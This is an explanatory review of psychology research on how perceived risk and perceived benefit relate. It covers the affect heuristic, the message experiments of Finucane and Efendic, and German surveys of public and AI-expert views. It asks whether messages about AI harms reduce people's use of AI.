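# Perceived risk, perceived benefit and the use of AI: do messages about AI's harms reduce uptake?

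## How perceived risk and benefit are measured, and what the question about AI is

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how dangerous people judge things to be, which often differs from how dangerous they are. Researchers have mainly used questionnaires since the 1970s, and one of their best-known findings is that people tend to see less benefit in technologies they consider riskier.

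Governments, researchers, journalists and campaign groups tell the public about harms that AI systems have caused or could cause, often hoping to win support for rules and oversight. If people who fear a technology also think it less useful, does hearing about AI's harms put them off using it? If so, the same messages that build support for limits on AI would also keep some people from using a tool that could have helped them.

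Perceived risk here means how risky a person says a technology is, usually on a rating scale, and perceived benefit means how useful or beneficial the person says it is. The inverse relation is the negative correlation between the two. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and is negative when high values of one thing go with low values of the other.)

### From accident statistics to rating scales

The rating scales came out of a dispute over method. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked how safe is safe enough, and looked for the answer in the risks society already tolerates. He assumed that trial and error had brought industries and pastimes to a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit, so accident figures and economic data would reveal the trade-offs people accept. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise his conclusions in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*.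 Starr concluded that the risk people accept from an activity grows with roughly the cube of its benefit, so they accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people will accept about a thousand times more risk from something voluntary, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them, such as food preservatives. Both conclusions depend on the assumed balance, and doubts about it led Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues to set the accident data aside and ask people directly.

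Their 1978 study had seventy-six participants, who were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their husbands. One group rated only the risks of thirty activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power, and the other rated only their benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), who reran the study online with wording as close to the original as they could manage, give the fullest description of the procedure in *What makes risk acceptable?* Participants first put the thirty items in order, then gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as much as the lowest item. There was no upper limit. Risk meant the risk of dying. Benefit meant everything good an activity brings to society in a year, from jobs and money to enjoyment and health, and the researchers asked the benefit group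 to ignore the dangers. Afterwards both groups said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. They also rated every item on nine further scales, such as how voluntary, how new and how dreaded its risk was.

A risk rating can reflect more than expected deaths. *Rating the Risks* describes the same rating task given to several groups, and compares their scores with technical estimates of annual deaths for the 25 items that had them. Experts' scores followed the estimates so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths, while lay people's scores followed them only moderately. The League members and a group of students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. Experts rated it much lower, and rated X-rays, surgery and swimming higher, than these groups did. Lay judgements of risk correlated closely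 with ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Perceived risk can therefore change when measured danger does not, and a message might change it.

### What the 1978 study found about risk and benefit

Later writers often cite this study as an early source for the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, list it among the studies in which greater perceived benefit went with lower perceived risk. Frank (2022), in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, describes its result as a negative correlation. However, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who worked on the original study, wrote that across hazards there seemed to be "little systematic relationship" between perceived existing risks and benefits.

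The 1978 data did show that *acceptable* risk rose with perceived benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had rated risk and 0.31 among those who had rated benefit. People would tolerate more danger from more useful things, which is the direction Starr had claimed. The researchers computed acceptable risk by dividing an item's perceived risk by the factor by which people wanted it reduced. In the later data, for example, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk, and the people who had rated risk wanted them about 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable risk of 6.3.

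Fox-Glassman and Weber asked 75 American adults to rate the same thirty items in August 2013. The order of the items had hardly changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation between the old and new lists of 0.91 for benefit and 0.83 for risk. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were again unrelated, with a correlation of about +0.07, and this time acceptable risk did not rise with benefit either. Risk and benefit were unrelated because the items covered every combination of high and low scores on the two scales. Surgery, police work, fire fighting and nuclear power were rated both dangerous and useful. Handguns and smoking were rated dangerous and not much use, vaccinations and antibiotics useful and fairly safe, and food colouring neither dangerous nor useful, with a score of 17 on both scales.

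The 1978 study's questions and list of items are a more likely explanation for its mixed results than its small size. *Reply to decision letter reviews*, a response to referees on a later replication, attributes the mixed results to the small number of items. With thirty items, a correlation must reach about 0.36 in size to be statistically significant. But later studies with other lists found correlations near −0.8, which thirty items would almost certainly have detected. Fox-Glassman, a referee on the replication plan, was unsure whether the 1978 risk–benefit correlation was "real or an artefact". The 1978 instructions told people to keep risk and benefit apart and narrowed risk to death, whereas later studies mostly asked how risky and how beneficial a thing was and left the rest to the respondent. The choice of items also matters. In *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of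 Some Health Issues*, 159 people judged 15 health-related items, and the direction of the relation depended on the item.

### Liking, disliking and why the relation is odd

Alhakami and Slovic (1994) made the inverse relation a subject in its own right in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*. They measured the relation in two ways and found it robust. They concluded that people confound risk and benefit in their minds, and they linked this to a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to call its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

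This link between three judgements doesn't show which comes first. Perhaps people dislike nuclear power because they have already concluded that it is dangerous and not worth having. Finucane and colleagues, including Alhakami and Slovic, acknowledged another possibility, that respondents work out a net figure, danger minus usefulness, and report it whether they are asked about risk or benefit. They themselves proposed that feeling comes first and that people base both judgements on it, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as the quality of goodness or badness that a person attaches to a thing, consciously or not.

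People's ratings of risk and benefit often show a strong inverse relation, which needs explaining because the world gives little reason for it. The danger of roller blades, for example, is a collision with a car and their benefit is an entertaining afternoon, and neither determines the other. Finucane and colleagues argue that, if anything, risk and benefit should rise together. Activities that bring great benefit may be dangerous or safe, but those that bring little benefit are unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would have banned them. This should produce a positive correlation across real activities. The argument is loose, since cigarettes remain on sale and bans come slowly, but it gives no support to a strong negative relation.

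### Which correlation?

The claim that people see risky technologies as less useful can rest on quite different calculations, which may give different results. Suppose three people rate two technologies from 0 to 10.

| | Technology X: risk, benefit | Technology Y: risk, benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6, 7 | 1, 3 |
| Person B | 7, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Person C | 8, 5 | 3, 1 |
| Average | 7, 6 | 2, 2 |

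In the column for X, people who see more risk see less benefit, so the correlation across people is perfectly negative. The same holds for Y. In the bottom row, X is both riskier and more useful than Y, so the correlation across technologies is positive. Both correlations come from the same answers, and differ only in whether each data point is a person or a technology's average.

Real ratings usually show a milder version of this, with both correlations negative but very different in size. Finucane and colleagues had students at the University of Western Australia rate 23 activities and technologies on seven-point scales. Among the 26 students who answered at their own pace, the correlation between the items' average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.75. Without cigarettes and solar power, the two most extreme items, it was −0.62. When the researchers instead correlated the students'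 risk and benefit ratings for each item separately, the average correlation was only −0.12. Only mobile phones (−0.44) and cars (−0.36) had significantly negative correlations. The correlation was −0.07 for nuclear power, the stock example in this literature, and +0.21 for air travel. With 26 students, each of these estimates is rough, but the gap between −0.75 and −0.12 is too wide for that to explain.

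An intermediate method correlates each person's own ratings, to test whether the items that person considers risky are also the ones they consider useless. The average correlation for the same students was −0.33. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found that the correlation weakened similarly in a larger Swedish sample that rated 64 activities, from −0.85 across the average ratings to a mean of −0.50 within each person's ratings. Averaging cancels out individual differences and leaves the group's shared view of each activity.

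Skagerlund and colleagues also had one group rate only risk and a separate group rate only benefit, and the correlation across activities was −0.86. This correlation can't be the result of people keeping their own risk and benefit answers consistent. But because nobody in those two groups gave both ratings, we can't learn much from it about any one person, and Skagerlund and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about individual minds from group averages. The 1978 design had the same limit, so the replication team added a third group to rate both risk and benefit. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, a more recent repeat of the study with 24 activities, every participant rated both.

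For AI, the correlation across people is the relevant one, because a message about AI's harms is meant to change what particular people think about a single technology, not how AI compares with bicycles or vaccinations. Someone using −0.75 as a guide would expect perceived benefit to fall a lot as perceived risk rises, while someone using −0.12 would expect it to hardly fall at all.

Even the right correlation does not measure the effect of a message. In the table, Person B rates the risk of X one point higher than Person A does and the benefit one point lower. But a news story that raised Person A's risk rating from 6 to 7 would not necessarily lower their benefit rating from 7 to 6. A and B may differ in age, in experience with the technology or in whom they trust, and any of these could produce both differences. Only an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the message can separate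 its effect from everything else.

### Kinds of message and kinds of outcome

The term "safety message" covers three kinds of communication, some of which could well have opposite effects. A harm message describes what AI has done or could do wrong, such as a report of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a scientist's warning about losing control of future systems. A point-of-use warning, such as "this chatbot can make mistakes", appears while a person is using an AI system. That person has already decided to use it, so the warning may change how far they rely on an answer without changing whether they come back. An assurance message describes what developers, regulators or others are doing to make AI safe, such as testing, rules or oversight. It also raises the subject of danger, but it is meant to calm people, so it may not have the same effect as a harm message.

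The effect a study finds also depends on which outcome it measures. Perceived risk is the outcome most directly related to a harm message, and a message that fails to raise it is unlikely to change much else through fear. Perceived benefit is relevant to the inverse relation, the tendency for people who see more risk in something to see less benefit in it. Uptake is whether and how much people use AI. Measuring it requires records of use, or at least honest reports, because people who say they intend to use AI less may go on using it as before. Support for safeguards is agreement with rules, oversight, slower development or other limits on AI.

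The worry behind the opening question is that a harm message raises perceived risk, which lowers perceived benefit through the inverse relation, which in turn leads people to use AI less. Each step could fail on its own. People might come to see AI as more dangerous but just as useful, as Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants saw surgery, or they might see less benefit in it but keep using it because their work requires it.

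Higher perceived risk does not automatically lead to support for safeguards either. The psychometric studies measured something close to this support, the factor by which people wanted a risk reduced. In 1978 this factor rose clearly with perceived risk, with correlations of 0.75 among people who had rated benefit and 0.66 among those who had rated risk. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was significant. Handguns had the highest risk score on the 2013 list but a reduction factor of about 1, meaning that on average people wanted that risk left as it was.

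## The view that one overall feeling drives both judgements

The worry that messages about AI's harms will put people off using it depends on a link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The affect heuristic, the best-known explanation of that link, implies more than a correlation. If it is right, people who learn that a technology is more dangerous than they thought will also come to think it less useful, even if they are told nothing about its usefulness.

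### One feeling, two answers

On this account, someone who hears "nuclear power" may think of cooling towers, the Chernobyl accident and cheap electricity, each with a faint good or bad feeling attached. Slovic and colleagues call this collection the "affect pool". When a questionnaire asks how risky nuclear power is, the person could try to recall accident figures, but it is quicker to sense whether the pool is good or bad overall. If it is bad, they answer that the risk is high. They use the same pool to judge the benefit, and answer that it is low. If this is right, people should rely on the shortcut most when a question is complicated or time is short.

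In this account the feeling comes before the judgements. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1980 that a feeling is often a person's first reaction to a thing, and that people who believe they chose something for good reasons often just liked it. Slovic and colleagues also draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the front of the brain. Their intelligence and memory were intact, but they no longer attached feelings to the consequences of their actions. In a card game, healthy players learned to avoid decks that paid well but occasionally brought a catastrophic loss. The patients did not learn this and lost a great deal of money. Supporters of the affect heuristic therefore think people need to rely on feeling to decide sensibly, although it can mislead them.

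If one feeling produces both ratings, anything that changes the feeling should change both. Finucane and colleagues made four predictions from this. News that a technology's risk is high should lower its perceived benefit, and news that the risk is low should raise it. News of a high benefit should lower perceived risk, and news of a low benefit should raise it. Someone who judged risk and benefit separately would show none of these changes. For example, a text about radioactive waste would not change their rating of nuclear power's benefit, because it contains no information about how much electricity a reactor produces.

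### Judging against the clock

Finucane and colleagues first tested the shortcut by limiting people's time to think. The 26 Australian students who rated 23 items at their own pace were one of two randomly assigned groups. The other 28 students had only 5.2 seconds for each item, with a clock that turned from green to red and a beep that continued until they answered. If people fall back on an overall feeling when they can't think a question through, the inverse relation should be stronger in the hurried group.

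The negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger under time pressure. The correlation across people, averaged over the items, was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. The hurried group had the more negative correlation for 19 of the 23 items, and the difference was largest for alcoholic drinks (−0.71 against +0.07). Haste alone should weaken any correlation by making answers more careless, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the increase.

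Slovic and colleagues overstated the result when they later wrote that the inverse relation "increased greatly" under time pressure. The groups were small, and they differed significantly on only five of the 23 items. When the researchers instead correlated each student's own risk and benefit ratings, the average correlation was −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The correlation between the items' average ratings hardly differed (−0.80 and −0.75). The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students took about 101 seconds over their risk ratings, and the others about 127.

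### Texts about one rating that changed the other

The second experiment is closer to a test of harm messages. In it, 213 University of Oregon students rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each student read only one kind of text, on high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The high-risk text on nuclear power described radioactive hazards at every stage from mining to waste storage, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and waste that people would have to guard for thousands of years. The low-risk text, in effect an assurance message, said that the industry's accident rate was comparable with that of other electricity producers and that federal regulators worked on site at every plant.

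After people read the low-risk text, their average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained nothing about benefits. With four kinds of text and three technologies, there were twelve such comparisons. In ten of them, the rating for the quality the text didn't mention moved in the predicted direction. The two exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives.

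These are averages, and most individual responses did not follow the pattern. According to the results section, 219 students each read three texts, giving 657 trials. The text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction in 50% of trials, left it unchanged in 33%, and moved it the wrong way in 16%. When the targeted rating moved as intended, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Both ratings therefore changed as the theory predicts in roughly a quarter of all trials.

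When a text did not change the rating it was about, the other rating usually didn't change either (in 64% of those cases). This suggests that a harm message must first persuade people that the danger is greater than they thought before it lowers perceived benefit. A warning that only repeats what people already believe should have little effect on perceived benefit.

### The replication

Two decades later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the original texts and ten-point scales and about seven times as many people. They preregistered it, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. The final sample was 1,552 people, half recruited in the United States and half in the United Kingdom.

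| What the text said about the technology | Rating the text left out | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Its risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Its benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Its benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. In the fourth case, the low-benefit texts persuaded people that the technologies were less useful but did not raise perceived risk, which if anything fell slightly. The two exceptions in the original experiment were of the same kind, so this is probably a real limit of the effect. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit, unlike news of danger, may be too mild to change how people feel about a technology. They also suggest that people may know that useless things are rarely very dangerous. A simpler explanation may be that the texts gave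 people little reason to be afraid. The one on natural gas, for example, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or for running motors.

The texts substantially affected the rating they didn't mention. Readers of the "high" and "low" texts differed by 2.56 points on the rating the text was about and by 1.15 points, in the opposite direction, on the other rating. These figures combine the risk and benefit texts, but the risk texts account for most of the 1.15-point gap. People who read that risk was high and people who read that it was low differed by about 1.75 points in perceived benefit, while readers of the two benefit texts differed by only about 0.5 points in perceived risk.

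This lopsidedness is the most important result for harm messages. A harm message is a high-risk text, and of the four kinds of text, high-risk texts had the largest effect on the rating they did not mention. If AI behaves like the technologies in the experiment, an account of its failures would lower its perceived benefit by about one point in ten, averaged over all readers, including those it failed to persuade. An assurance message would raise perceived benefit by slightly less. An advertisement about how useful AI is would make it seem somewhat safer without mentioning safety, which might weaken the demand for rules. But criticism that AI is useless would not make people more afraid of it.

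In both experiments, people gave their second ratings straight after reading, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted a week. They also read about only one side, whereas people who follow the news hear about AI's dangers and its uses together. The British sample originally included a group that read about both risks and benefits, but Efendic and colleagues left its 192 members out of the analysis. Because this group read about both, its ratings could not show whether information about one changes the rating of the other.

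### A feeling, a sum or a word

The replication makes it hard to doubt that telling people about risk changes their ratings of benefit, but it is much less clear why. The reason matters for anyone writing a harm message. If a feeling causes the effect, a calm, factual message should reduce perceived benefit less than a frightening one with the same facts. If people are doing something closer to arithmetic, tone should matter little.

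The arithmetic explanation is that people subtract risk from benefit, or the reverse, and report the net figure whether they are asked about risk or benefit. Finucane and colleagues wanted their experiments to rule this out. They reasoned that subtraction takes effort, so people in a hurry should do less of it and the inverse relation should weaken, but it was stronger under time pressure. This is some evidence against the arithmetic explanation, although someone who made up their mind about nuclear power years ago can report their net judgement in five seconds without doing the subtraction again.

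The experiment with the texts is weaker evidence against netting than it looks. It does count against the idea that people judge risk and benefit separately, because people who did so would have changed only the rating the text was about. But someone who reports a net figure would also lower their "benefit" rating after reading about radioactive waste. The net account and the affect heuristic make the same four predictions, three of which held.

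Skagerlund and colleagues asked separate groups about risk and benefit, but that doesn't settle the question either, because someone who sees only the benefit question can still subtract the dangers before answering. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study, they told the benefit group to ignore the dangers and found no inverse relation between risk and benefit. That result may favour the net account, although their list of items could also explain it.

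The inverse relation may also come partly from how people use the words. Efendic and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that in everyday speech "risky" means little more than "bad", and "beneficial" little more than "good". People who dislike a technology would then call it risky and not beneficial without holding any particular belief about accidents or output.

Loose use of the word "risk" is unlikely to explain the inverse relation, and the best evidence against that explanation comes from trained toxicologists. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey of members of the British Toxicological Society, whose ratings of risk and benefit showed the same inverse relation. The toxicologists also gave 30 chemicals, such as benzene and aspirin, a quick rating from bad to good. They then judged the risk from a tiny exposure, less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would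 begin to worry, so every chemical should have scored about equally low. Yet 95 of the 97 respondents tended to give higher risk ratings to the chemicals they had called bad, with a median correlation of −0.50 between the two ratings.

*Zależność odwrotna* ("inverse relation"), a Polish paper, describes an experiment in which lay people judged five ways of producing energy. Their feelings influenced their general judgements of risk and benefit but not their judgements of specific consequences. "How risky is AI?" is a very general question, so answers to it may mostly reflect whether people like AI. Liking or disliking AI is less likely to affect answers to a specific question, such as how often a chatbot gets medical facts wrong.

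The strongest objection to the affect heuristic is that neither of the experiments with texts shows that feeling is the cause. The theory says that the text changes a feeling and the feeling changes both ratings, but nobody measured how readers felt about the technologies before and after reading. Readers may instead have reasoned from one rating to the other. Someone who learns that reactors leave waste which people must guard for millennia could reasonably conclude, without any gut feeling, that nuclear power benefits society less overall. Efendic and colleagues found that changes in the rating the text was about were correlated with changes in the other rating, but we would expect that under either explanation.

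They also asked the American participants about their mood. The inverse relation was slightly stronger in people in a more pleasant mood, whereas an earlier experiment that put people in a bad mood had found it stronger in those people. The two results are hard to reconcile. Few of the participants were in a bad mood, and a person's mood on the day is different from their feeling about nuclear power.

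Supporters of the theory have not always been equally careful about what their experiments show. Finucane and colleagues wrote in 2000 that neither of their approaches "rules out the use of cognitive strategies". Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, wrote of the same two experiments that "they demonstrate that affect influences judgment directly". The first statement is right. The problem also extends beyond these two experiments. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a paper about climate change, notes that much research on feeling and risk assumes that feeling drives risk perception and not the other way round.

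Better evidence for the role of feeling comes from a study that kept the information constant. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* describes how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When another expert had written that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him. Only 21% refused when the expert had described the same risk as a 20% chance. Follow-up studies found that the first wording brought to mind frightening images of violent patients, and the second a fairly harmless individual. The study shows that images can change judgements of risk, but it isn't evidence about judgements of benefit.

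### Examples that come to mind

People may also judge risk by how many cases they can remember, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in the 1970s. For example, a person might estimate how common heart attacks are by recalling acquaintances who have had one. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, tested this heuristic against the affect heuristic in two studies with students. They asked which causes of death, such as different cancers, killed more people and how much public money it was worth spending to save one person from each. In the second study they also asked which cause carried the higher risk of dying.

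The number of deaths a student could recall among family, friends and acquaintances was the best overall predictor of the answers. Feelings, which the researchers measured mainly as dread, mattered relatively more for perceived risk and for the value of a life than for estimates of how many people die. Cases students knew only from the media played a negligible role.

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tested this with 143 Americans and 11 causes of death. For each cause, he asked participants to think of either two or eight people they knew of who had died of it. In some cases he also showed an unpleasant picture, such as a car crash. Asking for eight people rather than two raised the median estimate of yearly deaths from 25,000 to 30,000, and the median amount participants would spend to save one life from $40,000 to $50,000. The pictures changed neither figure.

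The comparison was uneven because the pictures barely affected how people felt, moving the average from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). Deaths from cancer or homicide are already unpleasant to think about, so a picture could add little. The recall task was not very strong either, since in 62.5% of cases participants could not think of anyone. Efendić also found signs that recall works through feeling, as people who remembered more deaths felt worse, and people who felt worse gave higher estimates. He calls this result tentative because the effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

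Neither study asked about benefits, so the availability heuristic can't by itself explain the inverse relation. A remembered accident may explain why someone thinks nuclear power is dangerous, but not why they then think it less beneficial. The heuristic does suggest which harm messages are likely to raise perceived risk. If the results carry over to AI, a friend's bad experience with a chatbot would raise it more than a news report about a stranger's.

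### When the relation weakens or disappears

Some people and some situations show little or no inverse relation. In *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars*, Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019) asked 1,484 people about self-driving cars, which very few had experienced at the time, and about their feelings when driving an ordinary car. People with negative feelings about driving saw both more risk and more benefit in self-driving cars, which is the opposite of what the affect heuristic predicts. Efendic and colleagues list this among the studies that did not find the usual relation.

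It is only a partial exception, because the feelings were about driving rather than self-driving cars. A person who hates driving has an obvious reason to want a machine to do it, but may expect to feel no safer as a passenger. Another feeling, people's sense of control while driving, fitted the usual pattern and was related in opposite directions to the risk and the benefit they saw in self-driving cars. With AI, too, people may have feelings about the task as well as the tool. Someone who dreads filling in tax forms could find an AI assistant both alarming and very attractive.

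Familiarity can also change how perceived risk and benefit are related. Slovic and colleagues cite Yoav Ganzach's study of how financial analysts judge stocks. The analysts seemed to judge unfamiliar stocks from a general attitude, so that a "good" stock had both high returns and low risk. For familiar stocks, they judged that higher returns came with higher risk, as finance textbooks teach. Expertise does not always have this effect, as the toxicologists show, but the analysts' results suggest that people who know a particular thing well rely less on an overall impression. For AI, those people would be regular users.

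Skagerlund and colleagues looked for differences in reasoning ability. They gave 41 Swedish university students a set of mental tests along with their list of 64 activities, and measured how strongly each student showed the inverse relation by the correlation within that student's own ratings. The correlations averaged −0.54 and ranged from −0.04 to −0.86.

Students who scored higher on tests of general intelligence, numeracy, arithmetic and cognitive reflection showed a weaker inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Cognitive reflection is the habit of checking an answer that springs to mind. In one test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think first that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Once the researchers allowed for general intelligence, only cognitive reflection was still associated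 with a weaker relation (correlation 0.32). Working memory made no difference.

This fits the idea of a shortcut that people can override, as does the experiment on time pressure. But 41 people is a small sample for so many tests, the remaining result was barely significant (p = 0.043), and Skagerlund and colleagues themselves advise caution. Careful reasoners may also pay closer attention to the wording and notice that a question about risk is not a request for a general opinion. So the result is also compatible with the net account and the vocabulary account.

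### What the view predicts for AI

If the affect heuristic holds for AI, a harm message that raises perceived risk should lower perceived benefit, even when the message contains nothing about what AI can or can't do. The effect should be strongest in people who know little about AI, answer quickly and are thinking about AI in general. It should be weaker in people who use a particular system every day and know what it is good for.

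Slovic and colleagues argue that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people pay little attention to its probability. A lottery jackpot feels much the same at odds of one in ten thousand or one in ten million. A warning about an AI catastrophe could therefore reduce perceived benefit about as much even if the writer adds that the chance is tiny. Vivid cases should also have more effect than statistics, and *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* cites an experiment in which warnings worked better as vivid stories than as frequencies of harm.

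Corrections may not undo the effect. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people learned that certain Chinese characters had pleasant meanings, such as beauty, and others had unpleasant meanings, such as disease. They still preferred the "pleasant" characters after learning that the true meanings were neutral, such as desk or linen. If feelings about AI work the same way, a false story about an AI system could keep lowering opinions of it after readers learn that the story was false. However, preferences among unfamiliar characters are very different from opinions about a technology that people use at work.

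None of this shows that people would use AI less. Neither Finucane's experiments nor the replication measured use or intention to use, and few people make daily decisions about using the technologies they covered, such as nuclear power. There is some evidence that feelings predict behaviour. Slovic and colleagues report that the feelings people attached to their images of different cities predicted where they took their holidays over the next 18 months. In Raue and colleagues' survey, people who saw less risk and more benefit in self-driving cars were more interested in using one. But choosing freely among many pleasant holiday destinations is different from deciding whether to use AI, and the survey measured only interest in cars that hardly anyone could buy.

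## Whether judgements of AI show the inverse relation

The experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives are a guide to AI only if people judge AI in a similar way. People in Germany seem to. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 adults there for *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* and found that those who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit in it. Surveys in Britain and elsewhere also find large numbers of people who are both hopeful and worried about AI, which is compatible with the German result.

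### Seventy-one statements about the future

Brauner and colleagues, communication researchers at RWTH Aachen University, surveyed an online panel matched to the German population in age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from helping people with their tasks to destroying humanity. Participants rated on six-step scales how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally and how useful it would be. They also rated whether they would see it as positive or negative (the "overall value" rating). The researchers rescaled all the answers to run from −100 to +100. A journal version of their preprint appeared in 2025 as *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*.

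The average statement scored 34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for overall value. These averages are a poor guide to views of AI itself, because the list included criminals misusing AI and AI determining warfare. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.524. Criminal misuse scored 68.4 for risk and −27.0 for benefit, while AI improving our health scored 5.2 for risk and 31.1 for benefit. But the pattern was loose, and 29 of the 71 statements scored above the midpoint on both scales. Self-driving cars, for example, scored 36.1 for risk and 22.3 for benefit.

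The size of this correlation depends heavily on which statements are on the list. Brauner and colleagues mention Berkson's paradox, in which the selection of cases creates a correlation that doesn't exist more widely. Researchers who write statements about AI naturally choose developments that are alarming or promising and leave out those that are neither. The statements that aren't alarming will therefore mostly be promising, which is enough to produce an inverse relation. Only two statements on the German list, about AI being humorous and AI creating valuable works of art, scored as both safe and useless. Without those two, the published averages give a correlation of −0.67 instead of −0.52. A list with more statements of this kind would presumably have shown a much weaker relation.

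Some statements also name a harm or a benefit outright, such as AI destroying many jobs or raising our standard of living, so it is unsurprising that people rated them in opposite ways on the two scales. By a rough sorting, 22 statements name a harm or benefit this way. The correlation across the other 49 is still about −0.46, so such wording explains only part of the relation.

Judging by a few of the averages, people seem to have reported a general reaction more than an estimate of consequences. The statement that AI helps us to have better relationships describes a benefit, yet it had the fifth-lowest benefit score (−33.8). People probably disliked the idea of AI in their relationships and gave it worse ratings on every scale. They also rated AI destroying humanity as less risky (42.3) than AI independently writing the news (50.3), perhaps because they thought destruction was unlikely.

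### The correlation across people

Brauner and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings over the 15 statements that person had seen. Across participants, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.639. This is far stronger than the −0.12 that Finucane and colleagues found among students under no time pressure, but their figure came from single items, and single answers vary a lot at random. Averaging 15 answers removes much of this variation and leaves the person's general attitude to AI. The −0.639 therefore describes differences in people's overall views of AI, and the correlation for any one use of AI is probably weaker.

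The random draw of statements can account for only a few per cent of the relation. Participants who happened to see statements about warfare, surveillance and criminal misuse would tend to give high risk and low benefit ratings. But an average over 15 random statements varies by only four or five points through this kind of luck, whereas the participants' averages seem to have varied by about 30.

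Speed may have mattered more. In the Australian experiment, time pressure strengthened the inverse relation. Here, the median participant finished the questionnaire in 9.8 minutes. With five ratings for each of 15 statements, that left less than eight seconds per rating, even if people spent no time on anything else.

The layout of the scales may also have affected the correlation. The 2024 preprint describes the risk scale as running from low to high and the benefit scale as running from useful to useless. With that layout, people who tended to tick towards the right would score high on risk and low on benefit, and this habit would create an inverse relation. A later paper on the same survey describes the benefit scale as running from useless to useful. In that case, the habit would have partly hidden the inverse relation, and the true correlation would be stronger than −0.639.

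The personal characteristics measured explain little of the correlation. Older people saw more risk (a correlation of 0.20 with age) and less benefit (−0.18), but together these would produce a correlation between risk and benefit of only about −0.04. How ready people felt to deal with AI explains a similarly small part. Most of the −0.639 correlation must come from something else that differs between people, such as a general liking or disliking of AI, or how they tend to answer questionnaires.

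### AI researchers

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany, to rate the same 71 statements. The peer-reviewed version is *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The AI researchers saw less risk than the public (19.3 against 34.7) and more benefit (15.3 against −5.2). The correlation between their ratings of risk and benefit was also weaker than the public's, at −0.295.

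The caption of the preprint's correlation table describes this figure, −0.295, as a correlation across the 71 topics, which would make it comparable with −0.524. The caption is almost certainly wrong. The accompanying text describes relations between individuals' ratings, and the table's figure for the public, −0.639, is the one the earlier paper gives as a correlation across people. The printed 95% confidence interval, −0.45 to −0.12, also matches 119 data points, whereas 71 would give −0.49 to −0.07. The correlation across people was therefore less than half as strong among the researchers as among the public.

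Ratings of individual statements show how the researchers judged risk and benefit separately. They rated an AI that knows everything about them as riskier than the public did (74.4 against 60.8) but slightly useful (9.0), whereas the public rated it useless (−22.0). They rated AI that can optimise itself at 30.4 for risk and 58.0 for benefit, while the public rated it at 43.0 and 11.6.

This fits the idea that people who know a subject well rely less on an overall impression, as with the financial analysts who judged familiar stocks. But people who think AI is dangerous and useless rarely make a career of it, and their absence narrows the range of attitudes in the group, which by itself weakens a correlation. Brauner and colleagues also recruited many of the researchers through their own academic contacts. The researchers were younger than the public sample (a median age of 36.5 against 51),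 93 of the 119 were men, and they answered in English instead of German. Any of these differences could have contributed to the weaker correlation.

### From perceived risk to overall value

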